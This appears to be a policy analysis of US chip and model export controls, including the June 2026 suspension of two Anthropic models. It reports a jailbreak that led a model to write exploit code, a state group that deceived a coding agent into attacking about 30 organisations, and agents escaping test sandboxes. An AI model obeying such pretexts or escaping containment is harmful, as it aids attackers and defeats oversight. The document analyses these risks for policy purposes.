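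BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the TPP of data centres that operate as a single pool, and also counts access through an intermediary. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve that red flag before shipping.

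Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need roughly a year to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese company could rent chips below the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model on them because training needs fast links between the chips.

The rule applies even to chips that left the United States long ago, which is unusual for an export control. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not published the factors it will weigh.

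The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand for any purpose, since BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). American-owned data centres abroad must still follow the limit on serving Chinese customers. A separate exemption covers computing used only for recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network, but not any system that generates new content.

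One large gap is geographical. According to ChinaTalk, the rule does not cover a Chinese firm that rents chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule had already barred such rentals, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves. If BIS is right, many companies broke the law for three years while following what looked like official advice.

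Enforcement may depend more on political will than on legal authority. When the Commerce Department announced the rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. ChinaTalk questions whether the department will enforce the rule, especially since Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Some operators are acting as though it will. Mint reports that the day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the data-centre company Damac abandoned a $49 million land deal and lost its deposit. Mint also reports that people in the industry expect some smaller firms with only Chinese customers to smuggle their chips into China instead. If they do, Chinese users would still get that compute, but through smuggling.

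Developers in China expect the rule to hurt them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China". A source cited in Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* said the restrictions could push Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, from November into 2027. Another source expected the gap between Moonshot's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These predictions come from people close to companies that want the rule relaxed.

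### Did Chinese companies train on barred Blackwell chips?

Nvidia's Blackwell chips are newer and faster than the Hopper generation, and the United States has never allowed their sale to China. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. He cited numerical patterns in the models' published weights that he considered distinctive of Blackwell hardware. American officials had made similar accusations about DeepSeek and Moonshot.

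This is more specific evidence than an anonymous tip because other researchers can examine the same weights. It is still an allegation, and a pattern in the weights can't show where the chips were or how a company got access to them. ChinaTalk notes that the companies could have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones. Renting chips before 19 November may have broken no rule, depending on whether BIS is right about its 2023 rule. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called accusations that Moonshot used restricted chips entirely unfounded.

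### Chips made in China

American enforcement can't stop China from making its own chips, although controls on chipmaking equipment and memory can slow production. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese-designed chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. That share doesn't show that China is nearly independent of foreign chips, because Nvidia can barely enter the market and the figure leaves out the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

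Chinese AI chip production is small compared with American output. CFR found that Huawei's production would equal about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

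Huawei's chip output is growing more slowly than Nvidia's. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the Institute for Progress study, says that Huawei has brought forward a new training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Chinese production. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, which will test whether those chips can support frontier training.

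### How long does a shortage delay a rival?

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that training a certain model takes an amount of compute *C* today, and that a rival has only a share *s* of it. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for the same result by a factor of *e* each year (here *e* is a yearly rate, not the mathematical constant). After *t* years the model needs only *C*/*e*ᵗ. The rival can train it once that amount has fallen to *sC*, so the delay in years is

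*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*e*).

The table shows this for a rival with a tenth of the compute it needs and for one with a sixteenth. The last column also uses a tenth but assumes the rival's compute grows 1.9-fold a year. That rate is implied by the Institute for Progress's forecast that China will go from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*e*) | Delay with 1/10 of the compute | Delay with 1/16 | Delay with 1/10, growing 1.9-fold a year |
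|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |

The delay depends as much on the pace of research as on the compute shortage. A rival with a tenth of the compute waits ten months if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, and more than two years if it improves threefold.

The first two columns depend on several assumptions. One is that the rival's stock of chips stays the same, which exaggerates the delay. Another is that the rival learns of every efficiency gain immediately, which understates the delay because companies keep some methods secret. The others are that the rival can use all its chips in one training run, that compute is its only obstacle, and that it can't steal the finished model or learn from its answers. The formula measures the time needed to reach a fixed level of ability, and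 the leading developer will have advanced further by then.

Actual models lag by much less than the table suggests. Epoch AI has measured a gap of about four months between the best open-weight models and the frontier, and UK AISI's work suggests four to six months. Chinese models lag somewhat longer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts their lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and the American advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1. Mahmood, testifying to a House committee, cited an Epoch AI finding of seven months on average since 2023. Under the formula, a tenfold shortage of computing power would cause a lag of only four months if efficiency improved a thousandfold a year, which nobody claims.

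Part of the explanation is that the formula leaves out growth in the leader's hardware. American developers reach each new level by adding chips as well as by using them better, so the level they reached a year ago took far less compute than today's. In a continuing race, *e* should therefore include growth in both hardware and efficiency, which shortens the expected lag. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. That corresponds to a combined improvement of about 13-fold a year.

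The institute attributes roughly half of the loss of the expected lead to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute it never had. CNAS (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented large-scale, unauthorized distillation by named Chinese entities. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved because of distillation. If the institute is right, stopping the practice could lengthen the American lead by about six months without new chip controls.

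The comparison between countries also leaves out how developers use their chips. American companies divide theirs among many models, experiments and customers, whereas a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one model and avoid approaches that others have already found don't work. Test scores can also make the lag look shorter than it is. Heffernan mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. American companies also have internal models that no public comparison includes.

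None of these lags measures how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because nobody knows how good their models would be if they could buy any chip they wanted. The controls might account for all of a six-month gap, or Chinese companies might be about that far behind even without them.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the delay from the November rule. If Chinese developers lost all their rented compute and replaced none of it, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that they would lose 24% of their compute. That would delay them by about three months at *e* = 3 and just over one month at *e* = 16. If rented clusters instead provide a third of frontier-usable compute, as ChinaTalk estimates, the delay would be between two and four and a half months. ChinaTalk's own figure of six months could be right if the rented share would otherwise have kept growing, but smuggling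 and licences for some data centres would both shorten the delay.

### What is a delay worth?

A delay of a few months helps only if people use it to prepare. Suppose an American model can find serious flaws in common software and a comparable Chinese model arrives six months later. In that time, defenders could repair many of the flaws, though this would help only organisations that install the repairs. Officials could also prepare for a freely downloadable model without safeguards.

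Some supporters of export controls want a lead over China so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies need as large a lead as possible to have "breathing room" for pacing their own development. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She therefore thinks fear of China will always be an argument against slowing down, whatever the measured lead. Her objection is serious because a country that always uses its lead to move faster gets little safety from it. Supporters could answer it by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would do with it.

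Controls might also strengthen the American position in negotiations, since Washington can offer to relax them, but the evidence for this from November is thin. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes punitive action on technology before meeting Xi Jinping, and the rule appeared three days before their summit in Shenzhen. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips and that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. Trump also suggested that week that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, once better chips exist. Offering a future concession without asking for anything in return weakens any bargaining power the ban provides.

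The main drawback of export controls is that a chip shortage gives China a reason to build its own industry. Huang long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (June 2026) argued that American companies had already lost their dominance of the Chinese chip market, and warned against risking their position elsewhere to hold China back. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will lose its chip sales to China, its visibility there and any ability to slow Chinese AI training.

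China's treatment of the H200 weakens this objection. When the United States offered to sell better chips, Chinese regulators kept most of them out to protect domestic producers, so the drive for self-sufficiency evidently continues whether or not the United States sells. Controls may still speed it up, because a Chinese developer with no alternative will put more effort into making Huawei's chips work. But Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's, so that effort is unlikely to make up for the lost American compute in the next year or two. The case against the controls is stronger over longer periods.

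### Dangerous systems that need few chips

Gupta and Reddie think chip export controls rest on the mistaken belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into building it. They call this belief the "LLM Mirage", after the large language models that make up most frontier AI. A specialised military system may need very little compute, and they give two examples that chip controls would not stop. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on Nvidia hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. The other example is a dataset of Chinese origin, called Zhousidun, for training software to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

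They add that Chinese companies trained strong general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules of the time. They also think a compute threshold is politically fragile. Because the government never specified which uses of AI it wanted to prevent, it could decide to allow H200 sales without having to weigh evidence about those uses. They would replace the compute threshold with a definition of weaponisation based on intent and demonstrated ability, and regularly updated tests for it.

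The military examples show that chip controls can't keep AI out of an opponent's weapons, but not that a system trained with little compute could cause a catastrophe on the scale considered here. A model that recognises a destroyer makes a missile more accurate, but the missile still does the damage. The systems that solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range and those that speed up AI research are general models that took enormous amounts of compute to train. For cyberattacks and automated AI research, a shortage of chips therefore restricts who can produce the first dangerous systems and how many copies a rival can run at once. The number of copies matters if the rival wants hundreds of agents to work on an attack or a research programme.

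Chip controls are harder to defend in the case of biology, because they offer little protection against specialised models trained on genetic or protein data. Such a model could be dangerous with far less compute than a general model requires, since its users would not need it to do anything else. It is uncertain whether it would help someone who lacks laboratory skill.

Using a finished model is also much cheaper than training one, as the low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range showed. Once a developer publishes a similarly capable model, or someone steals one, attackers can run it on hardware that chip thresholds were not meant to restrict.

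Gupta and Reddie's alternative also has a practical weakness. An exporter can look up a chip's score before shipping it, but can't test the weapon that a customer might build with it two years later. Officials could use tests of demonstrated ability to decide where to set the thresholds and when to change them, but someone would still have to decide whether each shipment of chips can cross the border.

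## Can export controls be applied to the models themselves?

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both went offline worldwide within hours because one American company could switch off all access to them. The controls would have done little about a model whose weights were already public, or one that a Chinese company had trained and released.

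### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with filters against dangerous cyber and biological requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

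Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

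The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick again allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier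 access to its most capable models, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests.

### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. But it had never used one against every foreign national. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

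According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, Lutnick cited two provisions:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
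- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The first provision covers a short list of countries, so it is an odd basis for cutting off users in Canada or Japan. The second involves interagency review and public notice. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

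Lutnick did not rely on classification 4E091, which the Biden administration's diffusion rule added to the control list to cover the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mayer Brown does not list it among the letter's legal grounds, and Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS was not enforcing it in June. It would have been a poor fit anyway, because it covered weights, and the weights of Fable and Mythos stayed with Anthropic while customers used the models over the internet.

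The letter applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency, since the person could take the knowledge home. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. A German engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa would have needed a licence to use Fable 5, but a colleague with a green card would not.

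The government's legal case is weakest on whether using a model counts as a "release" of technology. An employee who handles the weights has the technology itself, while a customer sees only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

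The government could respond that access to a model's answers makes distillation possible. But the rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument, that an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber tool might itself be controlled technology. That argument would support limits on particular answers better than the ban on the whole model that Lutnick ordered.

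Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the point.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick warned in the letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no evidence. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak serious enough to allow the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

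Foreign spies have already misused an American model over the internet, without stealing its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group told Anthropic's coding agent that the work was defensive testing, then had it attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

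Anthropic's objection was about the evidence in this case. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if jailbreaks like this were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

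If Anthropic's tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. Officials could also argue that one flaw in the safeguards suggested others, and that the model behind them was much more capable than Kimi K2.7. These concerns would justify a short suspension while experts checked. They don't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, or why the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar cyber abilities.

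Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the controls as proof that the blacklisting was right. Kessler said BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. No published document explains the difference between the two accounts.

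### What kind of control is this?

The June order gave the government a way to stop an American model against its developer's wishes, which the testing agreements do not provide. It came three days after Fable's release, even though Anthropic says American officials and UK AISI had helped test the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. The government can therefore use an is-informed letter to respond to a danger that pre-deployment evaluations missed, as long as the developer still controls access to the model.

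The threat of another letter may matter more than the 18 days did. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, initially only to a short list of government-approved partners.

But the threat could make developers less open. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the two sides settled in private letters, without publishing a standard for what triggered the action or what satisfied the government. Companies that expect a recall whenever they disclose a weakness may share less. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical criteria. Mayer Brown suggests using classification 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to show all developers which capabilities concern the government.

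Even with better criteria, an export control would restrict access by foreigners, whereas the danger depends on what the model can do and who is using it. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. A foreign agent with a convincing fake American identity might also have kept access.

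The order affected internal deployment because Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. But American employees could have kept using the models inside the company for any purpose, including automated AI research. Rozenshtein notes that such a control may also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In an open letter described in PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals made a similar complaint about defenders outside the company and asked the government to lift the controls.

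### Published weights and Chinese models

An is-informed letter can stop a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, because its developer can turn off the service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The export regulations reflect this limit by exempting software that is already widely available, and classification 4E091 covered only closed models. An order might still stop an American developer from publishing a model's weights if it arrived before their release.

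A Chinese company that trains and publishes a model in China exports nothing from the United States. BIS might claim authority over the model because the company used American chips, but the company would have little reason to obey, and the weights would already be on computers around the world.

How much this matters depends on how capable downloadable models are. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, released in July, included ExploitBench, a test based on 41 recent flaws in V8, software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A control on the best closed models can therefore still keep a valuable capability from attackers, but only until open-weight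 models catch up a few months later.

This gap came up in the June debate, when the four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models still in public use had the ability he was worried about. If they did, restricting one American company would mainly push its customers towards unrestricted alternatives, many of them Chinese.

The US government could instead restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States. These models may have security flaws, as CAISI found with DeepSeek, and weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the assessment. A restriction would protect American businesses that might otherwise build on an unsafe model. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophic attack, because it would not bind foreign attackers and an American criminal could use a copy in secret. It could also deprive defenders of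 a cheap tool that attackers would keep.

Restricting Chinese models would have to rely on import controls. Executive Order 13873, on threats from foreign adversaries to American communications technology, targets imports. That is partly why it was a poor fit for the Fable case, but it makes the order a more natural basis here. However, the emergency-powers law behind the order bars controls on "informational materials", and opponents could argue that published weights qualify.

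China may be the first to restrict its companies' future models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts have warned it could do so, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. That would slow the supply of new open-weight models more effectively than an American ban.

### The encryption precedent

The United States tried to control widely useful software once before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. The methods spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the technology industry pressed for change. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

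The comparison with encryption software works well for published weights, which people can also copy at almost no cost, but badly for hosted models. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on an ordinary computer, while rebuilding Fable 5 from a paper would take a large stock of chips and a great deal of specialist knowledge. Customers of a hosted model also never receive a copy, so the supplier can cut them off, as the June order showed.

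Even a published frontier model is harder to use than encryption software. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill 2.8 terabytes, about 35 times the memory of a standard H100 chip. A government or a well-funded criminal group can rent that much hardware, but a teenager with a laptop can't. Woodward and Rogoyski see a closer parallel in the movement of experts, who can take their knowledge of how to build frontier models to whichever country offers the best pay and equipment.

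### Dependence among allies

The order initially had no exemption for allies. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) criticized the order for treating a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a company in Berlin as equally dangerous. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allied governments also lost cyber capabilities. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

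Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country will be at a growing disadvantage if its enemies attack with such models while its own defenders are cut off from them. They compare this access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, despite its decades-long alliance with the United States, while Russia and China invested in their own systems.

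Copying a frontier model is harder than launching satellites in one respect, because the cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think all but a few countries should stop trying to match the leaders. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access, running models on domestic hardware, keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling resources with neighbours, and retaining skilled people.

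These measures protect against different things. A guarantee gives an ally access to the best models, but Washington could break it in a crisis, when the ally needed it most. An open-weight model on domestic hardware will keep working whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it will be weaker than the best hosted models, and newer versions may never be released. Woodward and Rogoyski, who published their paper as a draft without peer review, concede that the danger to allies is mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems, default passwords and other basic weaknesses, which a country can fix without access to a frontier model.

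## Which threats do the two tools together leave uncovered?

Pre-deployment evaluations and export controls together do almost nothing about an agent that escapes during training, research that moves too fast for people to oversee, or a company that abuses its own model. They do make it hard for an amateur to misuse a well-guarded American model over the internet, and they slow a rival state by some months.

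### Eight threats and two tools

The table below includes one threat not yet discussed, which is harm from many AI systems interacting. If hundreds of hospitals, banks and power companies ran agents built on one model, a flaw in that model could make all the agents fail on the same day, even if the model had passed every test when tested alone. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models and infrastructure can link failures like this. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) argues that analysts should often study people and machines together, because the outcome depends on how an organisation interprets a model's answers and acts on them.

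Each cell describes a tool as it stood in early December 2026 and leaves out every other defence.

| Threat | Pre-deployment evaluation | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur misuses a hosted American model | Prevents most attempts, if the developer responds to the results with strong safeguards | Delay: officials can suspend a model, as they did in June |
| A criminal uses an open-weight model | Only warns: users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights | Delay: a chip shortage slows the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models |
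| A state uses its own model | Only warns, and only about models that outsiders can obtain | Delay, probably by months |
| A state steals weights | Only warns: results show which weights most need protection | Delay slightly: a thief ignores licences but needs chips to run many copies |
| An agent escapes during training or testing | Does nothing: the escape happens before the test or during it | Do nothing: no chips or models cross a border |
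| AI-driven research outruns oversight | Does nothing while the model stays inside the company | Do nothing in the United States, but delay such research in China |
| A developer or government misuses its own model | Does nothing: the model does what its owner wants | Do nothing about an American owner |
| Many systems interact harmfully | Does nothing: testers usually examine one model at a time | Do nothing about systems that run at home |

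Testing mostly provides warning and export controls mostly cause delay, so their benefit depends on what people do with the warning or the extra time. Only one cell in the table contains "prevents", and even there it is the developer's safeguards that stop the user.

The open-weight rating is the most debatable. An American developer that finds a danger in testing can withhold the weights, which prevents misuse of that model but achieves little if similar weights are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how in dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have denied an attacker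 very little.

Removing the safeguards from public weights takes extra training that costs a few thousand dollars at most, according to Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He said that anyone searching Hugging Face with the right keywords could find 15,000 models already altered to stop them refusing requests. The largest open-weight models are somewhat easier to police. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most people will use these models through cloud companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. But neither pre-deployment evaluations nor export controls oblige cloud companies to look for criminals.

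Preventing the theft of model weights depends mainly on company security, and War on the Rocks (2025) argued that commercial companies will fail if they have to defend against a determined state. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing American model weights.

### An amateur with an account

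Suppose someone with no scientific training wants help making a pathogen and opens an account with an American developer. Before release, the developer's testers, and perhaps CAISI, tried the model without its safeguards and found that it gave useful answers about virology. Casper lists several ways the developer can respond. It can filter hazardous research out of the training data, train the model to refuse even when a user disguises the request, screen requests and answers automatically, and watch each account for suspicious patterns. Refusal training at the best companies uses more than a million hours of processor time to find and train against weaknesses.

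These layers reinforce one another. If a model refuses 91.5% of attempts to get round its rules, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's cyber tests, and a filter independently catches 90% of the rest, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Someone who keeps trying might still get an answer, but account monitoring is designed to detect repeated questions about pathogens. An amateur may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

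If the safeguards fail anyway, the Commerce Department can order the developer to cut off foreign users, as it did in June. But an American amateur might still have access.

An amateur whom one company turns away can try another or download a model without safeguards, so protection against misuse is only as good as the least careful developer's safeguards. Casper expects a large AI-enabled terrorist attack, if one happens, to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

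### An owner with an obedient model

Neither tool would work if the leaders of an American AI company wanted to use their best model to gain control over the government, though there is no known case of this.

If executives at an American AI company plotted to misuse its model, the company could buy its chips at home without an export licence and train the model without showing it to anyone. If it did allow a pre-deployment evaluation, the testers might find a very capable model that follows instructions reliably, which would normally count in its favour. The company could also switch off the safeguards that restrict its customers. An export control might keep foreign employees away from the model, but it would not restrict the American executives giving the orders. If the plotters were government officials instead, they might be running both the evaluations and the export controls.

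The remaining protection comes from employees who refuse to cooperate or talk to the press, a board that dismisses the executives, courts, and rival companies with equally good models. For this reason, the blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues against measures that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve advanced AI for a few. It allows for safety restrictions but argues that they should target specific, measurable risks.

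Limiting a powerful model to approved partners keeps it from amateurs and criminals, but also leaves more power with the owner and whoever approves the partners. It can therefore reduce one threat in the table while increasing another.

### From "uncovered" to "inadequate"

The table leaves out every defence except these two tools, so a row of "does nothing" doesn't prove that American policy is inadequate. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The two tools mainly reduce the threat, by limiting who has dangerous capabilities. Repairing software reduces vulnerability, and a good public health system reduces the consequences of an attack. Because the three are multiplied, a large enough reduction in vulnerability or consequence could keep the risk low even where both tools fail.

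Company security is the most relevant of these defences against escaping agents. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent testing failures on faulty test environments and says that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. He may be right about most of the known cases, but stronger defences did not prevent the September escape at OpenAI. Standards also protect only where companies apply them.

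Intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign military model that no American tester can examine, and they can help companies resist spies. They can warn of threats that evaluations and export controls do nothing about, but they cannot slow down a research programme inside an American company that nobody has asked them to watch.

Liability law also gives companies a reason to contain their agents if they expect to pay for the damage. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that liability, insurance and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Liability can deal with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

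A tool can be worth having even if it doesn't cover every threat. Suppose four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year. The chance of at least one is about 3.9%. If the tools halve the risk on two of the routes, the total falls to about 3.0%. That would be a large benefit for the price of a small testing office and some lost chip sales, though two-thirds of the remaining risk would come from the two routes the tools don't affect.

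This arithmetic overstates how much the tools protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can choose another. Safeguards on hosted models do little to stop a criminal who can download a model that is nearly as good. Accidents don't have this problem, because an agent's failure to escape one company's sandbox doesn't make an escape at another company more likely.

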